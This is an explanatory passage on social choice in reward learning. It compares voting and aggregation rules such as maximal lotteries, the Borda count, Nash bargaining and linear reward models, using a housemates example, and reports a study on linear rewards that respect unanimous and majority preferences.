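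Maximal lotteries also give the best guarantee on how much reward people lose when a system learns only from comparisons, according to a result that the survey reports. The result assumes that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a number η measures how reliably people choose the option they prefer. When η is large, slight and strong preferences lead to almost the same choices. If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee more than about 2/η of the highest average reward available, or about a tenth when η is 20. Maximal lotteries achieve this, while the option with the highest Borda count may do about half as well or worse. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

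Under some conditions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one makes it possible to distinguish a group that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly split with strong preferences on both sides, which a single comparison per person cannot do.

### When a reward model overrules everyone

The Borda count at least respects unanimity, but a reward model with limited features may not. Suppose a model describes the housemates' options by one feature, the hours of benefit each provides, which is 6 for heating, 2 for the gathering and 1 for the meal. It learns a single weight for this feature. Most people prefer heating to either alternative, and heating provides by far the most hours, so the best-fitting weight is positive. The model then ranks the gathering above the meal, although all five housemates prefer the meal. A negative weight would have ranked the meal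 above the gathering, but it would have fitted the votes about heating worse.

Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can happen with any linear reward trained in one of the usual ways. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (October 2026), Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy examine what it would take to prevent it. They aim for a reward that respects unanimous preferences, and also majority preferences when these contain no cycles. No such reward exists for the housemates if hours are the only feature. The majority ranks heating first, the meal second and the gathering third, but a positive weight on hours puts the gathering second and a negative weight puts heating last.

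They allow each option a small adjustment, called slack, and find the smallest total slack that produces the correct ranking. With a weight of 1, adding 1.1 to the meal gives heating 6, the meal 2.1 and the gathering 2. If the number of options is at most one more than the number of features, and the features have no special alignment, any ranking can be produced without slack. Real systems have far more possible answers than features. They also cannot apply slack to a new answer, so Nasipuri and colleagues designed a second method that also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong.

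They tested the methods on elections much like the housemates'. In each election, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to help them find common ground. Each trial combined 500 elections, with every statement represented by 768 features.

| Preferences that the linear reward reversed | Ordinary Bradley-Terry training | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
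| Other majority | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The improvement is large, but the researchers measured it on the same rankings they used for fitting, so it is unclear how well the method would handle new statements. It also matters which preferences a method reverses. Ignoring a unanimous preference is hard to defend when people are well informed, but ignoring a narrow majority may be right if the minority has much more at stake, as in the Pell Grant example.

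### Four ways to decide

The housemates could add up their scores, help whoever would be worst off, bargain, or vote. To help the worst off, they choose the option whose lowest individual score is highest. In the standard mathematical model of bargaining, they multiply each person's gain over what that person would have without an agreement. For now, we assume that everyone would have 0 without one.

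The table shows how changing the warm housemates' scores, without changing any of their choices, affects the result of each rule. The numbers compare heating with the meal.

| Rule | Original scores | Warm housemates' scores times ten | Warm housemates' scores minus 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Heating, 46 to 23 | Meal, 203 to 190 | Heating, 30 to 7 |
| Worst-off person | Heating, 8 to 1 | Heating, 10 to 1 | Meal, 1 to 0 |
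| Product of gains | Heating, 64,000 to 100 | Heating, 6,400,000 to 10,000 | Meal, 4 to 0 |
| Majority vote | Heating, 3 to 2 | Heating, 3 to 2 | Heating, 3 to 2 |
| Borda count | Meal, 7 to 6 | Meal, 7 to 6 | Meal, 7 to 6 |

Harsanyi's distinction between two kinds of comparison explains the first two rows. Adding scores requires comparing differences, such as how much each person would gain from heating. Subtracting 8 from the warm housemates' scores doesn't change those differences, so the sum still favours heating. Helping the worst off requires comparing levels, or how well off each person would be. The warm housemates originally score 8 for heating, so they seem comfortable whatever happens. After the subtraction they score 0 and seem the worst off.

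Bargaining needs neither comparison, because multiplying one person's gains by ten multiplies the product of everyone's gains by ten for every option. But the result depends on what each person would have without an agreement. Subtracting 8 is the same as assuming that the warm housemates would have had 8 anyway, so heating gains them nothing. If one person gains nothing, the product is zero, however much the others gain. The rule therefore protects minorities, but it also gives a veto to people with little at stake.

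Voting doesn't compare how strongly people prefer each option, so its results don't change with the strength of their preferences. It therefore treats a housemate who is made ill by the cold the same as one who would like the living room slightly warmer.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that even people who accept a weighted sum as the ideal may do better with other rules in practice. For the housemates, the sum is reasonable if they can agree roughly how much the cold bothers each of them, since the result would change only if the exchange rate were off by a factor of almost seven. A company training a reward model on millions of anonymous comparisons doesn't know how much each outcome matters to each person. It is in effect choosing a voting rule, and would do better to choose one deliberately than to get the Borda count by default.

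The housemates could also take turns, an option left out so far. Suppose heating really does nothing for the warm housemates, and everyone's benefits depend only on how many months they get each thing. The bargaining rule's product is then highest if they pay for heating in five months out of nine and for the meal in the other four. Adding up the scores would give the warm housemates no meals.
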